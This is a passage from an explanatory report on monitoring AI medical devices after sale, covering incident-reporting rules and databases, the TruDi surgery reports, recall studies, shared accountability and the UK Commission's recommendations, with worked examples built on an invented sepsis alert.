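| EU device law | Maker | Death or unexpected serious deterioration | National authority | 10 days |
| EU device law | Maker | Serious threat to public health | National authority | 2 days |
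| AI Act, from August 2028 | Maker of a medical device | Breach of laws that protect fundamental rights | National authority | 15 days, or 2 if widespread |

The deadlines, except those for corrections, run from the day the maker or hospital learns of the event. The hospital has ten working days to tell the maker, which then has 30 days to tell the FDA, so news of the septic shock could take about six weeks to reach the agency.

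American hospitals may report device malfunctions to the FDA, but they don't have to. If the nurse had distrusted the low score and called a doctor in time, the hospital would have had no duty to report the error. Near misses like that can warn of a fault without a patient being harmed. The reporting duties don't cover software that the law doesn't treat as a device, so nobody had to file a device report about the bromide poisoning.

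EU device law has one rule that suits AI better. Makers must report a statistically significant increase in less serious incidents if it could affect the balance of benefits and risks. A steady rise in false alarms might have to be reported, even though no single false alarm would.

Makers of medical devices will still report deaths and serious injuries under device law, while makers of most other high-risk AI systems will have to report them under the AI Act. For medical devices, the Act adds a duty to report breaches of fundamental rights, such as discrimination. If the sepsis alert kept missing cases in one ethnic group, the maker might have to report that even if nobody could trace a particular injury to it. Hospitals that identify a serious incident will have to tell the maker immediately, and then the authorities.

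### What the American database leaves out

American device reports go into MAUDE, the Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience database. The FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* lists fields for the lot number, the expiry date and whether somebody reused a single-use device. It lists none for the software version or for how many times people have used the product. A reporter can mention the version in the free text, but researchers then have to read every report to find it.

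*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined reports from 2010 to 2023 on 823 AI devices. Of the 943 reports, 857 described malfunctions, 84 injuries and two deaths. Two products, a system that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor, accounted for 594 of the reports. Their makers may be more diligent about reporting, so the high count doesn't mean these products are the most dangerous.

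Many of the reports lacked basic facts, and more often than reports on medical devices in general.

| Missing information | AI devices | Devices in general |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90.1% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 21.9% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 12.7% |

(The second figure for AI devices is 65% by the paper's own counts, still well above 43%.) The missing location matters more for AI than for a hip implant, because a model that works in one hospital may fail in another.

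Reports must be filed as malfunctions, injuries or deaths, and these categories can also mislead. Both deaths involved users of the glucose monitor, and both reports indicated no link to the device. In one injury report, a heart analysis had wrongly cleared a patient who later needed urgent treatment, but the maker traced the mistake to a human analyst, not the software. A remote heart-rate monitoring system had only two reports, both filed as malfunctions, but in both cases it had failed to send emergency alerts to the right people.

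More fundamentally, many AI failures aren't visible in any single patient. Babic and colleagues describe a hypothetical device that estimates an 80% chance of disease for each of 100 patients when only 30 of them are ill. The device is badly calibrated, but someone who sees only one of those patients has no event to report. MAUDE also has no category for drift, worse performance in one group of patients, or very different answers for similar patients.

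Most reports describe equipment problems. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a study of 266 reports on machine-learning devices, in which 16% described harm, 9% disruption to care and 4% near misses. Most of the rest described hazards that hadn't hurt anyone. One mammography device accounted for 184 of the reports, largely because of mechanical faults such as scanner arms that moved on their own. Only 18 reports concerned how people used a device, but ten of those involved harm, compared with 33 of the other 248. Five people had checked a home heart monitor during a heart attack and read "normal sinus rhythm" on the screen. The monitor could detect irregular rhythms but not heart attacks, and at least one of the five delayed getting help because of the result.

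Reviewers often cannot tell from a device report whether the AI played any part. *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (2024) covers 429 reports. The reviewers judged 108 (25%) potentially related to AI, and 148 (34%) contained too little information to decide. The share potentially related to AI could be anywhere from 25% to 60%.

Other countries' records are no easier to use. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* (Ong, Kale and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 20 regulators' databases and found that most don't mark which devices contain AI. As of May 2025, each EU country kept its own incident records because the incident section of the shared European database wasn't ready.

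The FDA is replacing MAUDE with a single system for reports on all the products it regulates. It launched the system, which publishes reports in real time, in March 2026 and planned to move device reports into it by the end of May. The move seems to have taken longer, since The Capitol Forum's *Capitol Forum Analysis of July MAUDE Data* (2026) still used the old database in August. Faster publication will help researchers spot clusters of similar reports. But the FDA's announcement doesn't mention collecting software versions or how often devices are used, and without that information the new system will have much the same gaps.

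### Injuries during sinus surgery

The TruDi Navigation System shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head during sinus operations. Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced in 2021 that it had added machine learning to the system. Tuoi Tre News' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), a Reuters investigation, describes what followed. There are three kinds of evidence, and each proves something different, so the case is easy to overstate.

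TruDi had seven malfunction reports and one injury report in about three years on the market before the change. After it, the FDA received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events. At least ten of those received up to November 2025 described injuries. Most of these injuries allegedly happened because the system misled surgeons about where their instruments were. One patient leaked cerebrospinal fluid from the nose, and two had strokes after damage to a major artery. The reports are unconfirmed, and the FDA sometimes receives several about the same incident.

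Both stroke patients sued in Texas, alleging that the AI contributed to their injuries. One of them also alleges that Acclarent aimed for only 80% accuracy in some of the new technology before adding it to the system. Acclarent denies the allegations in both suits and says it only distributed TruDi. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, says there is no credible evidence of a causal link. Reuters couldn't verify the claims, partly because a court order keeps some of the records private. The same surgeon, a paid consultant to Acclarent, performed both operations, so the two cases aren't independent evidence about the software.

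*Cause.* When Reuters published its investigation in February 2026, nobody had established that the AI injured anyone. Acclarent says the machine learning identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points that the surgeon picks. Most of the alleged errors concern the location of the instruments, which may depend on other parts of the system, so the AI may not have caused them. It could still have contributed, for example if a wrongly drawn structure made a correctly displayed instrument position look safe when it wasn't. To find out, investigators would need the software version, the scans and the instrument positions that the system displayed, and would have to compare those positions with where the instruments really were.

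Courts can order companies to hand over such records, but the process is slow. Mealey's *Parties In AI Surgery Error Suit Should Cure Discovery Dispute, Judge Warns* (2026) reports that in February 2026 a federal judge in Fort Worth urged both sides in a suit over AI-guided surgery, probably one of these two, to resolve a dispute about disclosing evidence.

More often, the maker investigates its own product. Tuoi Tre News also describes at least 16 reports that Medtronic's AI-assisted heart monitors had missed abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed all 16 and concluded that its device had missed only one. It blamed some of the others on the way data were displayed. Its conclusion may well be right, but outsiders can't check it because the company declined to explain every incident fully.

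### Why the reports give no injury rate

The TruDi reports rose roughly ninefold, from fewer than three a year to about 25. This increase doesn't show whether the operations became more dangerous, or by how much. The figures for operations in this table are invented.

| | Before AI | After, if use doubled | After, if use grew tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports per year | 2.7 | 25 | 25 |
| Operations per year | 2,000 | 4,000 | 20,000 |
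| Reports per 1,000 operations | 1.3 | 6.3 | 1.3 |

The same reports fit a device that became nearly five times as troublesome and one that didn't change.

Counting operations would solve only half the problem, because people don't report everything. Let *R* be the number of reports, *N* the number of uses and *c* the share of problems that somebody reports. The true rate of problems, *r*, is:

*r* = *R* / (*N* × *c*)

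Suppose use only doubled, but surgeons reported 5% of problems before the change and 25% afterwards, perhaps because the new feature made them more watchful. The true rate would be about 27 problems per 1,000 operations before and 25 after. For these reasons, the FDA warns against using the reports to calculate rates or compare devices. The 16% in the study of 266 reports has the same limit, because it is a share of reports and doesn't measure how often patients get hurt.

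Hospitals can estimate *c* by reviewing a random sample of records and checking how many of the injuries they find had already been reported. *N* should be easier to estimate because software can log every use automatically, whereas nobody knows exactly how often surgeons use a particular clamp.

The maker has to calculate the injury rate separately for each version. Suppose the sepsis alert has covered a million admissions and the maker knows of 40 serious injuries from missed cases. That is 4 per 100,000 admissions, within the maker's limit of 5. But if 30 of the injuries happened in 900,000 admissions on the old version and 10 in 100,000 on the new one, the rates are 3.3 and 10 per 100,000. The new version is over the limit even though the combined rate is within it.

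### What a usable report would contain

For the patient with septic shock, a useful report might look like this:

| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| Software | Version 2.3, installed nine days earlier, with a threshold of 20% |
| Patient and setting | Aged 71, general ward, night shift |
| Inputs | All the values used and when they arrived; the blood count was 26 hours old |
| Output | A score of 8% at 8 p.m., with no warning about the old result |
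| Staff response | The nurse saw the score and called a doctor at 2 a.m. |
| Outcome | Septic shock, seven days in intensive care, recovery |
| Rerun | 31% with the new blood count |
| Other patients | 14 more scored on old results that night, none known to be injured |
| Exposure | 100,000 admissions on this version, with ten known serious injuries |

Most of this could come from the software's logs, so the nurse would need to add only a few lines. The hospital can fill in every row except the last, which needs the maker's figures from all its customers.

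Even a perfect report describes only one event, so it can't reveal poor calibration or drift. Babic and colleagues therefore suggest that makers also send the FDA an update every three months if they have significantly changed the training data or if the conditions of use have changed. These updates would include checks for unstable answers and could compare results across groups of patients. For the sepsis alert, this would mostly mean sending the regulator results that a careful maker already has.

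### Correcting and recalling software

After investigators find a fault, the maker has to fix it everywhere. The FDA's *Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience* explains that a company can start a recall on its own, or after the FDA notifies it of a problem, asks for a recall or orders one. A US recall often means correcting a product where it is, so hospitals may keep using the software with an update or a warning. The FDA grades recalls from class I, for the most dangerous problems, to class III, where injury is unlikely. According to Hardian Health's *Is post-market surveillance of AI devices working?*, the rough equivalent in the EU and the UK is a "field safety corrective action".

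For the sepsis alert, the maker would first warn every hospital about old blood counts. It would then release a version that shows "no score" in such cases, test it like any other update, and confirm that each hospital had installed it. These steps protect only future patients, so the maker and the hospitals should also search the stored records for people who got a wrong score before the fault was fixed. Sepsis patients will usually have recovered or died by then, but someone whom eye-screening software wrongly cleared a year ago may still have time to save their sight.

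*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) examined whether AI devices with weaker evidence were more likely to be recalled. It followed 903 devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024. Makers had recalled 43 of them (4.8%), after a median of 458 days.

| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
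| Reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| None | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Information missing | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

The difference in these raw rates may not be due to clinical studies alone, because the groups may differ in other ways. Makers recalled 12.1% of products that combine software with hardware and 2.1% of software-only products. Hardware can break for reasons unrelated to AI, so if products with hardware were also less likely to have a study, the lack of a study would look more dangerous than it is.

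Ren and colleagues adjusted for such differences and calculated a *hazard ratio*, which compares how fast recalls occur in two groups, with 1 meaning no difference. For devices with missing study information, compared with those that had a study, it was 1.39, with a 95% credible interval from 0.84 to 3.52. The data are therefore compatible with a slightly lower risk of recall, no difference, or more than three times the risk. The paper's summary nevertheless states that these devices had an increased likelihood of recall. The researchers had decided to count a factor as raising the risk if the ratio had at least an 80% probability of being above 1, a much looser standard than most medical research uses. They don't list having no study among the factors that met it, although devices known to have no study had the highest raw recall rate.

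The adjusted figure may also be too low. The statistical method is designed to pull uncertain estimates towards 1, which is sensible with only 43 recalls. The model also adjusts for problems found after release, such as people using a device in ways its maker didn't expect. If skipping a clinical study leads to such problems, and those lead to recalls, adjusting for them removes part of the effect of skipping the study. The results give reason to suspect that missing evidence matters, but they are too weak to show how much.

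A recall can be a sign that the maker checks its device for faults. A maker that reviews its logs and corrects a fault within a week will have a recall on its record, while a competitor with the same fault that never looks for missed cases will have none. A hospital choosing between them should ask what went wrong, how the maker found out, and how long patients were exposed before it acted.

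## Dividing duties among makers, hospitals and regulators

Finding a fault in an AI system and warning everyone it affects usually takes more than one organisation, because each has only part of the evidence.

| | What it can see | What it usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Maker | The model, its training data, every version, and complaints from all customers | What happened to the patients afterwards |
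| Hospital | Its patients' records and outcomes, and how staff respond to the output | How the model works, and results from other hospitals |
| Regulator | Reports about many hospitals and competing products | Problems that nobody has reported |

Suppose 40 small hospitals use the invented sepsis alert, and each has 2,000 admissions and 60 sepsis cases a year. The alert normally misses 12% of cases, or about seven a year at each hospital. But at eight of the hospitals, the record software rounds patients' temperatures before passing them on, and the alert misses 24%, or about 14 a year at each.

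None of the eight hospitals counts its missed cases, because each assumes that the maker is monitoring the product. The maker checks its logs, which record alerts but not diagnoses. At each affected hospital, the fault lowers the number of alerts in a year from about 150 to 143, which could easily be chance. The regulator waits for reports, but staff don't send any, because some patients with sepsis die even with good care. If the hospitals shared their diagnoses and the maker compared results by type of record software, three months of data from the eight would show about 29 missed cases instead of the expected 14.

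Involving three parties doesn't guarantee three checks. If each party independently catches half of all faults, only one fault in eight goes undetected. If two of them stop checking because they trust the third, half go undetected.

### How many hospitals test their tools

Paige Nong and colleagues analysed answers from 2,425 hospitals to the American Hospital Association's 2023 survey. About 65% used predictive models, most often from the company that supplied their record software. Of the hospitals that used models, 61% had checked the models' accuracy on their own patients' data and 44% had checked for bias.

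The federal health technology office reported higher figures from the 2024 survey, when 71% of hospitals used predictive models. Of those hospitals, 82% evaluated models for accuracy, 74% evaluated them for bias, and 79% evaluated or monitored them after introduction. The hospitals reported this themselves, and the figures don't show how thorough the checks were. A hospital that looked at one month of alerts could give the same answer as one that reviewed a year of missed cases.

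Nong and colleagues found that hospitals were more likely to conduct local evaluations if they had higher operating margins, belonged to a larger health system, or built their own models. AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on healthcare quality, notes that some hospitals may already have dedicated AI governance teams while others are only starting to explore the technology.

Poorer hospitals are at a disadvantage partly because much of the work of testing and monitoring AI tools is the same whatever a hospital's size. Suppose a hospital has ten tools, and each takes 200 hours of this work a year. The total is 2,000 hours, about one full-time job. That is 2.4 minutes per admission at a hospital with 50,000 admissions a year, but an hour at one with 2,000. The smaller hospital's results are also less precise because it has fewer cases. Yet it may need the testing more, since its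 patients and equipment are less likely to resemble those in the training data.

### Accreditation and disclosure

Most American hospitals use accreditation to show that they qualify for Medicare payments, so accreditors have a lot of influence over them. In September 2025 the largest accreditor, the Joint Commission, published guidance on AI with the Coalition for Health AI, a group that includes health systems and technology companies. Under the guidance, hospitals should make someone responsible for AI, assess tools for risk and bias, monitor them in use, train staff and report safety events confidentially. But the guidance is voluntary, so a hospital can ignore it and keep its accreditation. The two organisations said detailed playbooks and a voluntary certification would follow.

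Hospitals also need to know how a model was built. Under federal rules that took effect in January 2025, makers of certified health record software must give users access to 31 kinds of information about the predictive models they supply, covering the training data, the intended use, and any tests of accuracy and fairness. The rules don't require disclosure about models hospitals buy elsewhere. In December 2025 the US health department proposed removing the requirement as part of a wider effort to cut regulation. Hospitals would be safer asking for the same information in their contracts.

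### The dispute over accountability

In autumn 2026, patients, healthcare providers and device companies sent the FDA hundreds of comments on its generative AI discussion paper (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*). Provider groups want technology companies to be responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices. They argue that the makers are best equipped to evaluate the devices (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*).

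The evidence on automation bias supports the providers, since biased predictions made American clinicians less accurate even when the predictions came with explanations. Clinicians who can't reliably spot a bad prediction may still take the blame for it. Providers are generally expected to treat AI as a supplement to their own judgement, which leaves them liable, according to HealthExec's *From Capitol Hill to a hospital near you?* In 2024 Tom Lawton and colleagues warned that clinicians could become "liability sinks", absorbing legal responsibility for systems they don't control.

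The makers' best argument is that hospitals and clinicians control part of the risk. A hospital chooses the alert threshold, decides who receives the alerts and employs the people who answer them. A clinician can examine the patient, while the model has only the record. American courts already apply a similar idea in the "learned intermediary" doctrine, under which a maker can generally meet its duty to warn patients by warning their doctor. Makers also object to the cost of extra duties. If they had to monitor every site, they would probably raise prices or stop selling to small hospitals, whose patients might then lose a useful tool.

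The sepsis alert shows why neither side can do the whole job. Its remaining risk was 3.6 serious harms per 100,000 admissions:

0.03 × 0.12 × 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.000036

These numbers are the share of patients who develop sepsis, the share of cases the alert misses, the share of misses in which staff rely on the absence of an alert, and the chance that the resulting delay causes serious harm. The maker has the most influence over the miss rate, and the hospital over how often staff rely on the absence of an alert. If the maker halves the miss rate, the risk halves at every hospital that installs the update. A hospital that halves its staff's reliance protects only its own patients, and it has to keep training new staff. Improving the model is therefore often the more efficient way to reduce harm.

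But suppose that staff at one busy hospital rely on the absence of an alert in 40% of the cases the model misses. The risk there would be 14.4 per 100,000, and the maker would have to cut the miss rate from 12% to about 4% to get back under its limit of 5 per 100,000. Training the staff or adding routine checks would probably be easier. So makers should be responsible for the model's accuracy at each site, including comparing sites. Hospitals should be responsible for how their staff use the model, and should send makers the outcome data they need.

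The FDA can impose only some of these duties. It regulates devices, not the practice of medicine, so it can require a maker to monitor a product much more easily than it can tell a hospital how many nurses should answer the alerts. Hospitals' duties would have to come mainly from accreditors, Medicare, state law or contracts.

### The UK Commission's recommendations

The UK is trying to cover both sides in one framework. Its National Commission heard from more than 12,000 people and published 44 recommendations on 10 September 2026. They include staged authorisation, continuous monitoring, public safety information and stronger powers for the MHRA (*Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint*, 2026). The government accepted all 44 on 6 October, but MHRA's *Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026) shows that much remains to be settled.

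| Recommendation | What it would mean | Position in the October announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Staged authorisation | Hospitals use a new system under close supervision before it gets fuller authorisation | The government is exploring it |
| Continuous monitoring | Makers and hospitals track a device throughout its working life | A test programme has funding, but no date for a duty |
| Public safety information | Anyone can look up a device's safety record, including incidents | Accepted, with no date |
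| Stronger powers | The MHRA can act more forcefully, including through fines | Accepted, with no date |

In the test programme, AI Airlock, makers work with the MHRA and healthcare organisations to try out ways of regulating real products. It has three more years of government funding, and its third phase focuses on monitoring products after sale. The MHRA planned to choose the first participants in November 2026.

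The MHRA promised draft guidance by December 2026 on managing changes to AI devices, which could give the UK something like the American change control plan. In 2027 it will consult on which AI products count as devices and how to classify them. A roadmap with timelines and responsibilities for all 44 recommendations is due by spring 2027.

The Commission compares staged authorisation to the L-plates that learner drivers display in the UK. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports that the early stages could take place at hospitals that can show they are ready for AI. That would protect the first patients, because those hospitals are more likely to notice a problem. But they probably have more staff and better computers than most. If a sepsis alert works at three well-equipped teaching hospitals, regulators still won't know how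 it performs on a ward with two nurses at night. The later stages should therefore include ordinary hospitals, with extra help to monitor the system.

The Commission wants makers, hospitals, professionals and regulators to have distinct responsibilities for systems already in use. Contracts would set out each side's risk controls, so that frontline staff aren't "left carrying the full weight of post-deployment responsibilities", as HTN quotes the Commission. Bone (2026), in *Clarity on AI responsibilities in healthcare needed, National Commission says*, reports a related finding that professionals need to know their responsibilities when they use AI.

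Contracts will help only if hospitals can negotiate decent terms. In 2009 Ross Koppel and David Kreda described American contracts for health record software that protected the seller from liability even when its product was at fault. A small hospital buying from a large company may have little choice but to accept such terms. Standard terms written by the NHS or the MHRA would protect it more than a general instruction to agree with the seller on who does what.

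Sharing responsibility can also leave tasks undone. The Health Services Safety Investigations Body, which investigates patient safety in England, welcomed the recommendations in *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI* (2026). In that response, its interim chief executive, Rosie Benneyworth, said that managing AI's safety is not the responsibility of any one organisation and called for clear lines of accountability. Both points are right, but each task still needs one owner. If a maker and a hospital are jointly responsible for counting missed sepsis cases, each may assume the other is doing it.

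### Products and incidents the regulator doesn't see

The MHRA can't monitor products it knows little about. According to HTN, the Commission found that makers classify many AI devices as class I themselves, which limits understanding of the devices' risks and benefits. It said some of these devices may need more oversight than self-registration before hospitals use them.

Other products aren't regulated as devices. Recent MHRA guidance excludes some ambient voice software, which listens to consultations, if it is only meant to transcribe, summarise, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to review. The agency leaves users to work out what they need for safe use, which puts most of the burden on the hospital. Yet a wrong summary can affect care, as it did for the London man whose record listed diabetes he didn't have. The Health Services Safety Investigations Body has started investigating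 the use of this software in hospitals.

Incident reports have gaps too. People can report suspected problems with medicines and devices to the MHRA through its Yellow Card scheme. But HTN reports that respondents to the Commission's call for evidence complained of underreporting and said many people don't know the scheme exists. The Commission recommends improving the scheme and having makers report more regularly on performance. Regular reporting by makers may matter more for AI, because doctors can't report missed cases they never hear about.

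Whether NHS hospitals can do their part is uncertain. Jennifer Dixon, who runs the Health Foundation, the charity that supported the Commission's research, said "the real test" would be whether the NHS has the capacity, skills and systems to use and monitor AI safely on the scale needed. The Commission proposes a toolbox to help hospitals judge whether they are ready and a shared collection of good practice. These would save hospitals some work but would not supply analysts. The October announcement mentions money for AI Airlock but not for monitoring in hospitals.

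The government's acceptance of a recommendation also doesn't create a duty by itself. HTN's *Government accepts 15 recommendations on the regulation of AI* (2025) describes an earlier set of promises, including one that makers should work with health institutions on evidence that their devices are likely to perform safely. Eighteen months later, the Commission was still recommending clearer responsibilities for makers and health institutions.

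### One page for the sepsis alert

A hospital can assign duties without waiting for a regulator. Suppose it has 1,000 admissions a week and about 130 cases of sepsis a month. It can write the duties on a page, the first half of which lists who watches each measure.

| Measure | Who watches it | How often | When to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients without a recent blood count | Hospital IT team | Daily | More than 15%, when 5% is normal |
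| Alerts with no response after 30 minutes | Senior nurse for the wards | Weekly | More than 5% |
| Sepsis cases the alert missed | Lead doctor for sepsis | Monthly | 24 or more, when about 16 is normal |
| Missed cases by age, language and ward | Hospital quality team | Quarterly, pooled with other hospitals | A group's miss rate is clearly above the average |
| Miss rates by hospital and software version | Maker | Monthly | A hospital or version is clearly worse than the rest |

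The maker's duty depends on the lead doctor sending it the missed cases, so the contract should cover both duties. The contract should also require the maker to warn every hospital of a serious fault the same day, and it should let the hospital switch off the alert without a penalty.

The second half of the page covers suspension.

| Decision | Who makes it | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Mute the alert on one ward | Nurse in charge | For up to 12 hours, after telling the senior doctor on call |
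| Suspend it across the hospital | Senior doctor on call | At any hour, without asking the maker |
| Suspend it at every hospital | Maker, or the regulator by order | Hospitals get a warning first, so they can start manual checks |
| Turn it back on | Medical director, advised by the lead doctor for sepsis and the IT team | The cause is known, the corrected version passes on last month's patients, and a week's silent running shows no problem |

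Someone on duty overnight should have the power to suspend the alert, because a fault may affect dozens of patients before the medical director is available. Turning the alert back on is less urgent and needs more evidence. The manager who bought the system shouldn't make that decision alone, since admitting that it doesn't work may be embarrassing.

The doctor on call will rarely be certain that the alert is faulty. Let *b* be the number of extra patients harmed each month if the hospital suspends a working alert and relies on manual checks. Let *h* be the number of extra patients harmed if it keeps a faulty alert instead of using those checks. If *p* is the probability of a fault, suspending the alert does less harm on average when:

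*p* > *b* / (*b* + *h*)

If *b* is 1 and *h* is 3, the doctor should suspend the alert once a fault seems more than 25% likely. Better manual checks would make suspension safer. If they reduced *b* to 0.5, *h* would rise to 3.5, because a faulty alert would compare worse with manual checks, and the threshold would fall to 12.5%.

The page therefore also has to describe how staff work without the alert. Nurses could measure each patient's vital signs every four hours and calculate a score by hand. The National Early Warning Score, used in UK hospitals, gives points for abnormal breathing, blood pressure, temperature and other signs. Nurses would call a doctor to the bedside if the score was high or if they were concerned about the patient. The nurse in charge would keep a list of patients waiting for review and hand it over at each shift change.

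If adding up the score by hand takes one minute, a ward with 28 patients needs almost three more hours of nursing time a day. The hospital should rehearse this twice a year, including once at night, with the alert still running in the background to catch anyone the manual checks miss. If a ward can't spare the time, the hospital needs to arrange extra staff before relying on the plan. Otherwise, the doctor on call may keep a faulty alert running because the ward can't manage without it.
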